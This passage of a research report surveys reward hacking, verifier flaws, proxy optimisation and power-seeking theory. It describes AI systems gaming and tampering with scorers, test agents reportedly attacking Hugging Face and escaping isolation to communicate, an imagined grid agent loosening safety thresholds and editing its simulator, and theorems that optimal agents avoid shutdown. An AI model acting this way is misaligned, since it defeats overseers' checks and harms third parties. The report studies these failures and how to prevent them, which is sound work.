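Developers can also look for wrong answers that a verifier accepts before training begins. In *verifier fuzzing*, a program generates many flawed answers and records which ones the verifier accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tries this on verifiers with planted bugs. The buggy verifier for arithmetic accepted 83.2% of the wrong answers, often because the right number appeared before the wrong final answer. The one for *tool calls*, the structured messages a model sends to operate other software, accepted 86.9%, and the one for code accepted 55.7%. Stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong answers.

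Ray added the stricter checks one at a time to see which mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the wrong answers accepted from 100 out of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and reading the number more strictly removed the rest. For code, the buggy verifier accepted programs that merely printed the expected result. Ignoring printed text reduced the wrong programs accepted from 55 out of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

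Ray then ran a simple search that repeatedly modified the highest-scoring answers. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of the resulting answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, it accepted 76.2%. Reward and measured correctness had to agree in the second search because the same program supplied both, but the rise from 15.4% to 76.2% reflects a real difference in the answers. The strict verifier is only a proxy for the truth, and Ray didn't train any neural networks.

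Results from existing software were harder to interpret. The open-source program math-verify accepted all ten test answers that contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the developer asked for. Another program, jsonschema, got an apparently perfect result by accepting none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it couldn't read any of the messages and so never checked their contents.

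## Optimisers that change the score or reach beyond the task

In the experiments with damaged scores, the models could only write answers for a fixed program to mark. An agent that can also run commands on the computer that does the marking may be able to raise its recorded score without succeeding at the task, or it may succeed by means that do serious harm elsewhere. Both can happen even when the measure defines success at the task perfectly, as checkmate does in chess.

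### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the first problem by giving every state two rewards. The true reward is what the state is worth to the designers, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. A *corruption function* turns the first into the second, and in most states it changes nothing. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The observed reward there is always the maximum, whatever the true reward, so a robot that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower.

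Knowing that some rewards may be corrupt doesn't necessarily help the agent. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and any kind of corruption is possible. For every world in which a state is worth r, there is another in which it is worth 1 − r and the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, and doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

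That result allows any corruption, but they also prove that an agent can do badly under generous assumptions. Suppose at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that does its best to maximise true reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step on average, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. It settles in the state that looks best and has no way to discover that it is corrupt.

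One remedy is to let the agent learn a state's value while it is in other states. If at most q states give false reports, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q different states gives the true value, so three reports are enough when q is 1. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough. This remedy is easy to apply when the measure is exact, because anyone can replay the moves of a chess game from the starting position or check a proof again on a different computer.

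Another remedy is *quantilisation*, where the agent picks at random among options with a high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If 1,000 states look good and 10 of them are corrupt, the agent ends up in a corrupt one 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser may go straight to one. But the agent also accepts options that are merely good, which gives up the advantage of a constitutive measure, that one could safely search for the best option.

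### Gaming and tampering

Researchers often distinguish *gaming* a measure from *tampering* with it. An agent games a measure when it gets an undeserved high score without altering the scoring process, as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling endlessly. It tampers when it corrupts the process, for example by changing a sensor or the memory that stores the score, or by editing the results file of a chess game.

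Skalse and colleagues call this distinction "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, as long as the description of a state includes the tampering's effects. Everitt and colleagues don't separate the two in their model of corrupted rewards either. They count the boat's loop as a corrupt state, because the observed reward there is high and the true reward is zero.

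The distinction between gaming and tampering is still useful for constitutive measures. If the measure is a win under the rules of chess, an agent can't game it, because every win under the rules is a real one. It can only tamper, by making the software record a win that didn't happen. But the classification depends on exactly what the measure is. If developers reward an agent whenever the results file lists it as the winner, an agent that edits the file has met their criterion, and one could equally call that gaming.

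### Agents that went after the score

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) to beat a chess engine. Some of the models exploited the environment instead of just playing chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) cite this as a demonstration of the problem but note that it comes from a single toy setting.

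Their own study uses eight settings where a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to answer a series of tasks, but the description of one task is missing, and the scoring program checks little more than that every answer is present and in the right format. A model exploits this if it makes up an answer and doesn't mention the missing description. In another, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects the wrong output.

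Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning with reinforcement learning. This training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Telling models not to exploit particular flaws, or letting them give up on a task, reduced exploitation substantially but didn't eliminate it.

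All eight settings have flawed measures by design, so the study doesn't test what happens when a measure is exact. An exact score would have given no credit for an invented answer. But the study suggests that reasoning training can make models more inclined to raise their scores in unintended ways. If such a model can't find a flaw in the measure, it might look for one in the system that records the result.

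In a much larger incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be "understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than stealing the answers.

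The agents could already produce the flags. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could break in through the specified weakness, but they had found another way to work out the flags. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they were trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

A flag is only evidence that the agent broke in as specified, so this wasn't an attack on a perfect measure. But an exact measure can put an agent in the same position. If someone asks for a proof of a false statement, no honest work will earn a passing score, and the agent can get one only by exploiting a fault in the scoring. A sound proof kernel will never accept such a proof, however long the agent tries, but the agent may be able to tamper with the computer that stores the kernel's verdicts.

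METR's conclusion about motives is less certain than its account of events. It rests largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

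### Proving the Riemann hypothesis at any cost

The worry about harm done in pursuit of an exact goal is much older than these agents. The standard example is a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts how Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that attempts the proof by turning the planet, and everyone on it, into computing resources. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a machine that uses all the matter in the solar system, and says the idea is "possibly" Minsky's.

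The scoring in this story can be faultless, and the agent may well find a genuine proof. The problem is that the agent will give up anything else for a slightly higher chance of an accepted proof, because nothing else affects its score. More hardware raises that chance at least slightly, so the agent will take every computer on Earth if that moves it from 99% to 99.1%.

The measure defines success at the task, and the score is computed exactly, without interference. But the person who set the task also wanted other things, such as to stay alive, and the measure doesn't cover the effects that pursuing it has on those things.

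Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that stories like this treat three different claims as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

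This doesn't answer the story as told, since Minsky's agent has only one goal by stipulation, but it does raise the question of whether anyone will build such an agent. Thorstad thinks developers don't need to hard-code a single crude aim, because language models already understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

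A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act when it is working towards a score. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. The attack supports the claim that agents will sometimes go beyond their tasks in pursuit of a score, but it was very far from disempowering humanity, so it doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim.

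### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether people who fear that machines will seek power are merely projecting human instincts onto them. They fixed an environment, meaning a set of states and the possible moves between them, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a corridor, from which the agent can go to state A or state B and stay there. There are six ways to assign long-run rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the corridor is the better choice in the other four. If the corridor led to 999 states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

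The general proof applies when the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind the other. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the door with fewer options into one that favours the door with more. Each reward function that favours the smaller set therefore has a partner that favours the larger, so the door with more options is optimal at least as often as the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this lower bound from half to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a toy environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

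Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as how well it could do from there on average over many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state it is in. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Shutdown leaves no choice, and they conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from switching them off, "if physically possible".

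They acknowledge that this result concerns optimal policies in finite environments, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated ones. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from anyone else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later thesis, extends the theory to learned policies.

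Thorstad focuses on that last gap. He argues that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control, and that an agent could want to be better placed to achieve its goals because its goal is to save the whales. He also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

His next objection concerns the theorem's counting method. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. With 1,000 states in Dreamland and two beyond the corridor, the best state is in Dreamland for 1,000 of every 1,002 assignments. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland. But if it doesn't, because any sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then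 the original count was also weak evidence that an agent would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises the reward function it has, not rearrangements of it. Counting rearrangements is informative only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some may be more likely than others, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

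These objections weaken the theorem as a forecast about AI systems in general. They are less reassuring about an agent with a known, exact goal, because nobody needs to count reward functions in that case. An agent rewarded only for proving the Riemann hypothesis gets nothing if someone switches it off before it finds a proof, and has some chance of a reward if it keeps running. Adding Dreamland doesn't change this, because no state there contains a proof. Whether such an agent would seize computers depends on how much they would help, whether it could get them, and whether its training had given it any other concerns.

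### Programs that can only output moves or proofs

AlphaZero pursued an exact goal through millions of games, and nobody had to worry that it would take over other computers. This was because it could only choose legal moves, not because it had good values. Legal moves lead only to other legal positions, so no sequence of them can edit the result or acquire hardware. Even if training had searched every possible policy of this kind, the best one would still only have chosen moves.

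In Everitt and colleagues' model, corruption is impossible if every state is safe, but they warn that this assumption often doesn't hold. However, only the states an agent can reach matter. A computer running a chess program could be in many states where it records the wrong result, but if the program can't reach any of them, the score stays accurate. Restricting the program's actions in this way also satisfies the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues derived, because if the true and recorded results agree for every available policy, they rank those policies identically.

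For a program that can only play a game, the result on power applies only within the game. Under most reward functions, the best way to play Pac-Man involves staying alive, which harms no one. In chess, keeping options open might mean keeping pieces on the board. No move in either game can stop an operator from turning off the machine, so the condition "if physically possible" isn't met.

A program that can only submit proofs to a checker is in much the same position. Its operators decide how much hardware it gets and when to stop. A version of Minsky's machine built this way would use up its allotted computing time and quite possibly fail to settle the Riemann hypothesis, even if it might have succeeded with more hardware.

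The restriction has to hold for the physical system, not just for the designers' description of it. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of building an oscillator. Its designers presumably hadn't considered that it could receive radio. For a program that outputs text, the most likely weak point is whatever reads the text. Faults in the software around a proof kernel have already let false proofs through, and a worse fault could let a submission change other things on the machine.

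An optimiser can also affect the outside world through the people who read its output. A chess move chosen from 32 legal ones carries only five bits of information, but a proof thousands of lines long can contain much besides mathematics. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can let the kernel check the proof and never read it. Understanding the proof does require reading it, but anyone who wants that has a goal beyond getting a proof the kernel accepts.

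### What tools and network access change

Developers give agents command lines, files and internet connections to make them more useful. With these tools, an agent looking for a proof can run calculations, search the literature and write its own search programs. The same kernel checks the proof, and its verdict is as reliable as before, but the agent can now reach many more states. These may include states in which the record of the verdict is false, or ones in which the agent is using somebody else's computers.

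Some tools add more risk than others. A calculator that accepts a formula and returns a number adds almost nothing to what an agent can affect, but with a command line on a networked machine, the agent may be able to do nearly everything a person at that keyboard could.

Developers can protect the score fairly simply when the measure is exact. For a proof, they fix the statement to be proved before the agent starts, then check the finished proof on a computer that the agent has never been able to reach. For a game, they replay the agent's list of moves under the rules. Editing the board or the results file then gains the agent nothing, provided that any reward used in training also comes from this separate check. Developers can move a learned judge to a separate computer too, but this does not remove the judge's own errors.

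A separate check does not prevent harm outside the task. The kernel will correctly accept a valid proof even if the agent stole computing time to find it. To prevent the theft, developers have to limit what the agent can do, through permissions, spending caps and isolation from networks. These limits must hold even when the agent could score higher by getting around them. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Operators may discover only afterwards what an agent was able to reach.

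Developers could also deduct points for harm, so that taking over a computer loses more points than a proof earns. That would require a program that detects harm as reliably as a kernel checks proofs. Developers could list particular harms, as a programmer adds clauses to the specification of a sort, but an agent with broad access can cause harms nobody has listed. The proof's score would still be exact, but the deduction would only be a proxy for everything else people care about.

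## Why a partial measure of an open-ended goal fails

A deduction for harm can cover only the harms that somebody has thought of and can measure. The same limit applies to any measure of an *open-ended goal*, one whose relevant features nobody can fully list or measure in advance. Good research is one such goal. A university can count papers and citations, but it can't list everything that makes research good, and some of the qualities it could list, such as originality, are very hard to measure.

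*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem with the one economists and lawyers face when they write contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. People working under an incomplete contract consider what their community regards as wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will need the same ability. It urges researchers to see a misspecified reward as a fundamental problem and "not merely the result of poor engineering".

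An incomplete measure isn't always harmful, though. A university that rewards publications may well get better research, at least for a while. The outcome depends on what happens to the features the measure leaves out.

### Features that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the problem with four ingredients.

- Features: a list of numbers describes the state of the world, with one number for each thing a person cares about. More of each is better.
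- Cost: raising any feature raises the cost of the state, and the optimiser can reach only states within a fixed budget.
- Minimums: each feature has a lowest possible value.
- Proxy: the score rises with every feature it includes and ignores the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their goal is to maximise the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement. The sum of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that it eventually fell below that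 value whichever two of the four were optimised.

If no feature can fall below zero, the best ranking has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Maximising revenue plus engagement gives about 7.1 of each of those two features and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the optimiser settles in a state with the highest possible score, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum.

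1. Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest possible score, but some omitted feature is still above its minimum.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The score stays the same, because the proxy ignores the feature.
3. The cost falls, because every feature adds to the cost, so part of the budget is now unspent.
4. Spend it on a small increase in a feature that the proxy includes. The new state is affordable and has a higher score.
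5. This contradicts step 1, so no omitted feature can be above its minimum.

The proof shows where the optimiser ends up without involving the goal. It doesn't show whether that outcome is bad or how long the optimiser takes to reach it.

Step 4 also assumes that the optimiser can always get a little more of some included feature. If a score has a maximum, the optimiser may reach it with budget to spare and then have no reason to cut anything else. For example, a chess program that has won a game can't improve its result. But if extra hardware always makes a win slightly more likely, a program that maximises its *chance* of winning may never reach the maximum.

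### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* works through a case with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget caps 2ˣ + 2ʸ at 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before.

The best state divides the budget equally. Both 2ˣ and 2ʸ are then 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the goal is about 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises happiness alone. It reduces beauty to 0, which still uses 1 unit of the budget because 2⁰ = 1. The remaining 19 units allow a happiness of about 4.25, which is also the value of the goal because beauty adds nothing.

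Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. In the table, the optimiser is assumed to first raise happiness as far as it can without affecting beauty, and only then to start giving up beauty for more happiness.

| Starting point (x, y) | Goal at the start | Goal before beauty falls | Goal when happiness is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

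From (3, 3), the goal ends well below where it began. From (2, 2), it ends slightly higher, although stopping earlier would have been much better. The last trades are especially bad because cutting beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only 0.08.

### When the result is worse than the starting point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of the goal, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good, ignoring the minimums, must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Continuing to change the world in one direction will then eventually exceed the budget or reduce the goal below that level.

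Under this condition, they prove that maximising any incomplete proxy pushes the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the optimiser would lower it to −10. Happiness would rise only to 4.32, and the goal would fall to −5.68.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that the goal will fall, given the minimums that features actually have. His example satisfies the condition, yet an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) reaches a better outcome than it started with, because beauty can't go below 0.

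The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1, so that a state with a higher sum still gets a higher number. The best state is unchanged, and maximising happiness still leads away from it. But every attainable state now has a value of at least 0, however far below zero its beauty is, so the set of attainable states with a value of at least 0 is unbounded and the condition fails.

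He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every state that is best by the goal to have at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't lead to a best state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state has a beauty of 3.32. The shortfall is about 2.40, so measuring and pursuing the full goal would be worthwhile if the resources needed were worth less than that.

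People rarely achieve the best possible state, however, so missing it may not count as harm. *Actual Balance* instead uses the present state for comparison. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so the example satisfies Actual Balance at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

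Given the theorem, Actual Balance is close to restating what it is meant to explain. If every state without beauty is worse than the present, and the optimiser ends in a state without beauty, the result is obviously worse. The condition is still useful because people can judge whether it holds in a given case. Neth considers a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers might make up for slightly less significance per paper, but no number of papers would make up for having almost no significance. That seems right for any department that already does decent research.

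A partial measure can also fail when Actual Balance doesn't hold. Suppose two features that the measure omits can substitute for each other, as two sources of clean water might. Losing either one may be tolerable, but the optimiser will minimise both.

### What would have happened otherwise

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, rather than with the present state. This baseline includes any improvements that people would have made themselves. If people at (2, 2) would have reached (3, 3) without help, an optimiser that takes them to 4.25 leaves them 1.75 worse off, even though it improved on the starting point.

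*Correlated Proxies* (2024), which provides the looser test of hackability described earlier, also compares results with existing behaviour. In its traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of traffic among human drivers. The proxy fails the test because optimising it produces a lower true reward than typical human driving.

A result can be worse than this baseline without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad a result is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Their example is a city in the computer game Minecraft. If every block in the game's world were chosen at random, almost nothing the builders wanted would remain, but the result would still be better than a city designed to horrify them. The severity of a failure is the share of the distance between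 the two reference points that the agent loses. If the baseline is worth 7.8 and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, as in one of their examples, an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of that distance.

### When leaving something out does no harm

A proxy can safely omit things that don't matter. Someone who cares only about winning at chess wouldn't object if a program sacrificed everything else to win, but very few people care about nothing else.

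An omitted feature can also matter to the goal but be a worse use of the budget than the feature the proxy measures. In another of Neth's examples, the goal is x + 2y, the budget requires x + y to be at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the goal, so the best plan is to put the whole budget into y. Maximising the proxy leads to the same plan.

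Finally, failure doesn't follow if the features don't compete for the same resources. In a variant of Neth's example, original to this report, happiness and beauty have separate budgets, so 2ˣ and 2ʸ can each be at most 10. Cutting beauty no longer frees resources for happiness, so the proof fails at step 4. An optimiser that maximises happiness raises it to 3.32 and gains nothing by changing beauty. If it leaves beauty alone, the goal rises from 6 to 6.32 when the starting point is (3, 3), and from 4 to 5.32 when it is (2, 2).

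Separate budgets only remove the incentive to do damage. The optimiser still has no incentive to improve beauty, so the goal never reaches 6.64. It also has no incentive to protect beauty, so it could still destroy some by accident.

Raising a partial score can increase or reduce the true value, depending on whether tasks compete for resources. The cleaning robot from earlier gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 1.5 and the other rooms 1 each, and the robot currently cleans the kitchen and the attic, for a value of 2.5. If its battery lasts for all three rooms, it can raise its score by adding the bedroom, and the value rises to 3.5. If the battery lasts for only two rooms, it can raise its score only by cleaning the bedroom instead of the kitchen, and the value falls to 2.

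A chess program that runs on one computer for a fixed time differs in the same way from Minsky's imagined theorem prover, which competes with everyone on Earth for matter and energy. Money, electricity and people's attention are shared resources, and an agent with broad access can usually get more of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter remedy, in which the optimiser must keep every omitted feature at its current level. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then an equal gain in the goal. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. A fixed budget doesn't require anyone to list the features, but it prevents only the harm from using up resources.

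### Adding what is missing

Designers could also change the proxy as they go, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can work in theory. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much the goal gains for each extra unit of budget allocated to that feature. At regular intervals, the designers build a new proxy from the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds the other features constant.

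Suppose the website starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5. Trading well-being for engagement then brings those two to 5 as well, which raises the total to 20, the highest possible.

Neth objects that the designers would at some point have to measure well-being, which they left out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it. They would also need to know how much each feature matters and hold constant things they can't observe. If they could do all that, they would hardly need a proxy.

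He has more hope for the modest plan of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to judge when effects are delayed, or when an unrelated event, such as a natural disaster, is doing harm at the same time.

Another approach is to add a clause to the measure for each failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* imagines an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could rule out both tricks once they knew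 about them, but the paper argues that too many failures are possible to exclude them all in advance.

The paper's lower bound on the information a safe proxy needs supports this claim but rests on a strong assumption. Roughly, the proxy must identify enough acceptable outcomes that the agent can bring about at least one. Suppose even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of achieving any particular outcome, pursuing an arbitrary objective is worth about 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the designers want at least 0.5. By the paper's formula, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes, of information about what they want.

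But the main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular. For example, someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday won't want one on Tuesday either. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to have the same value, and the paper argues that the requirement would remain very large. It leaves more realistic kinds of regularity to future work.

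### Narrow tasks and broad values

A developer might avoid measuring an open-ended goal by giving the system a narrow task that has an exact measure. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for such a task still can't guarantee that nothing else gets worse. They treat it as a proxy for a second reward function, which represents people's broad values. People care about more than the task, so the two rewards rank some policies differently. The pair must therefore be hackable, according to the theorem about agents that can freely adjust their action probabilities.

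They conclude that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Encoding those values may be intractable, so they suggest considering other methods, such as training systems to imitate people or respect constraints.

This argument also applies to constitutive measures, such as the result of a chess game. Computing that result exactly doesn't help, because the disagreement is between two different goals.

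The argument is weaker as a prediction of harm. It assumes that a reward function can represent people's broad values at all, which some scholars dispute, and a proxy that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues constructed proxies by hand, found reward hacking in five of nine settings, and detected none in the other four.

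They want future research to consider how likely an optimiser is to encounter each reversal and how much value it would lose. They worry little about complex behaviour that is good but scores badly, since an optimiser is unlikely to find it. They do worry about simple behaviour of that kind, because an agent may learn it early in training. Developers might then come to trust the proxy, and further optimisation could replace the good behaviour with something that scores better.

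Restricting the available policies can remove the reversals, but this depends on which policies remain, not how many. In an example based on one from Skalse and colleagues, policies A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the proxy scores them 2, 1 and 1. Suppose the agent must either choose A or toss a weighted coin between B and C. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but the proxy never reverses the goal, because every weighting scores 1 and A is better than all of them. If the agent can also mix A with C, the proxy becomes hackable. Choosing A 10% of the time and C otherwise scores 1.1, compared with 1 for B, but is worth only 1.2, compared with 2 for B.

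A guarantee can also cover so few policies that it is of limited use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. If the maximiser scores higher on the proxy than the reference policy, it is at least as good by the goal. The guarantee doesn't rule out that training passed through a better policy before reaching the maximiser.

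Limiting a program to legal chess moves helps for a different reason. The program can still adjust the probability of each move, so the theorem still applies. But if its moves don't affect the rest of the world, all its policies have the same broad value, so there is no ranking of policies to reverse.

Longer games use more electricity, so a policy that wins slightly more often by prolonging its games could score higher but be slightly worse overall. The score and overall value are then a hackable pair, but the most anyone can lose is the cost of the electricity. The policies available to an agent with a command line and network access differ far more in overall value, so it could be disastrous if the score ranked the worse of two policies higher.

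## Attempts to give open-ended goals an exact measure

Nobody can list everything that makes mathematics good, but a program can check whether a formal proof is correct. A developer can therefore score correctness exactly and leave people to judge the other qualities. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a move from training AI models on people's ratings to training them on verifiable rewards. It calls the Lean compiler the "supreme verifier" in mathematics.

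### Correct proofs and important ones

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times's *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that one result, on the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

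OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that OpenAI had Lean proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. This is the best argument for splitting the goal, because a proof kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, and human referees can't quickly read 700 papers, many of them over 100 pages long.

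However, a Lean proof doesn't necessarily show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which would have misled anyone who took it as a check on the original argument.

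Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who hopes to learn from the paper would be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

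So far, mathematicians have learned little from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He believes the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

Proving a result correct doesn't show how important it is either. One of the October results reportedly lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25, which would be an enormous improvement on the limit of 2.371177 that Dupont and colleagues certified earlier in the year. But a summary that thezvi quotes says nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Lean can confirm such a theorem, but it can't measure whether the theorem matters more to theorists than a faster program would to engineers.

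### When solving a problem stops being evidence of insight

One could try to measure importance by using problems that mathematicians already consider important. According to thezvi, OpenAI's model solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking. The list is fixed in advance, so a model can't raise its score by proving trivial theorems.

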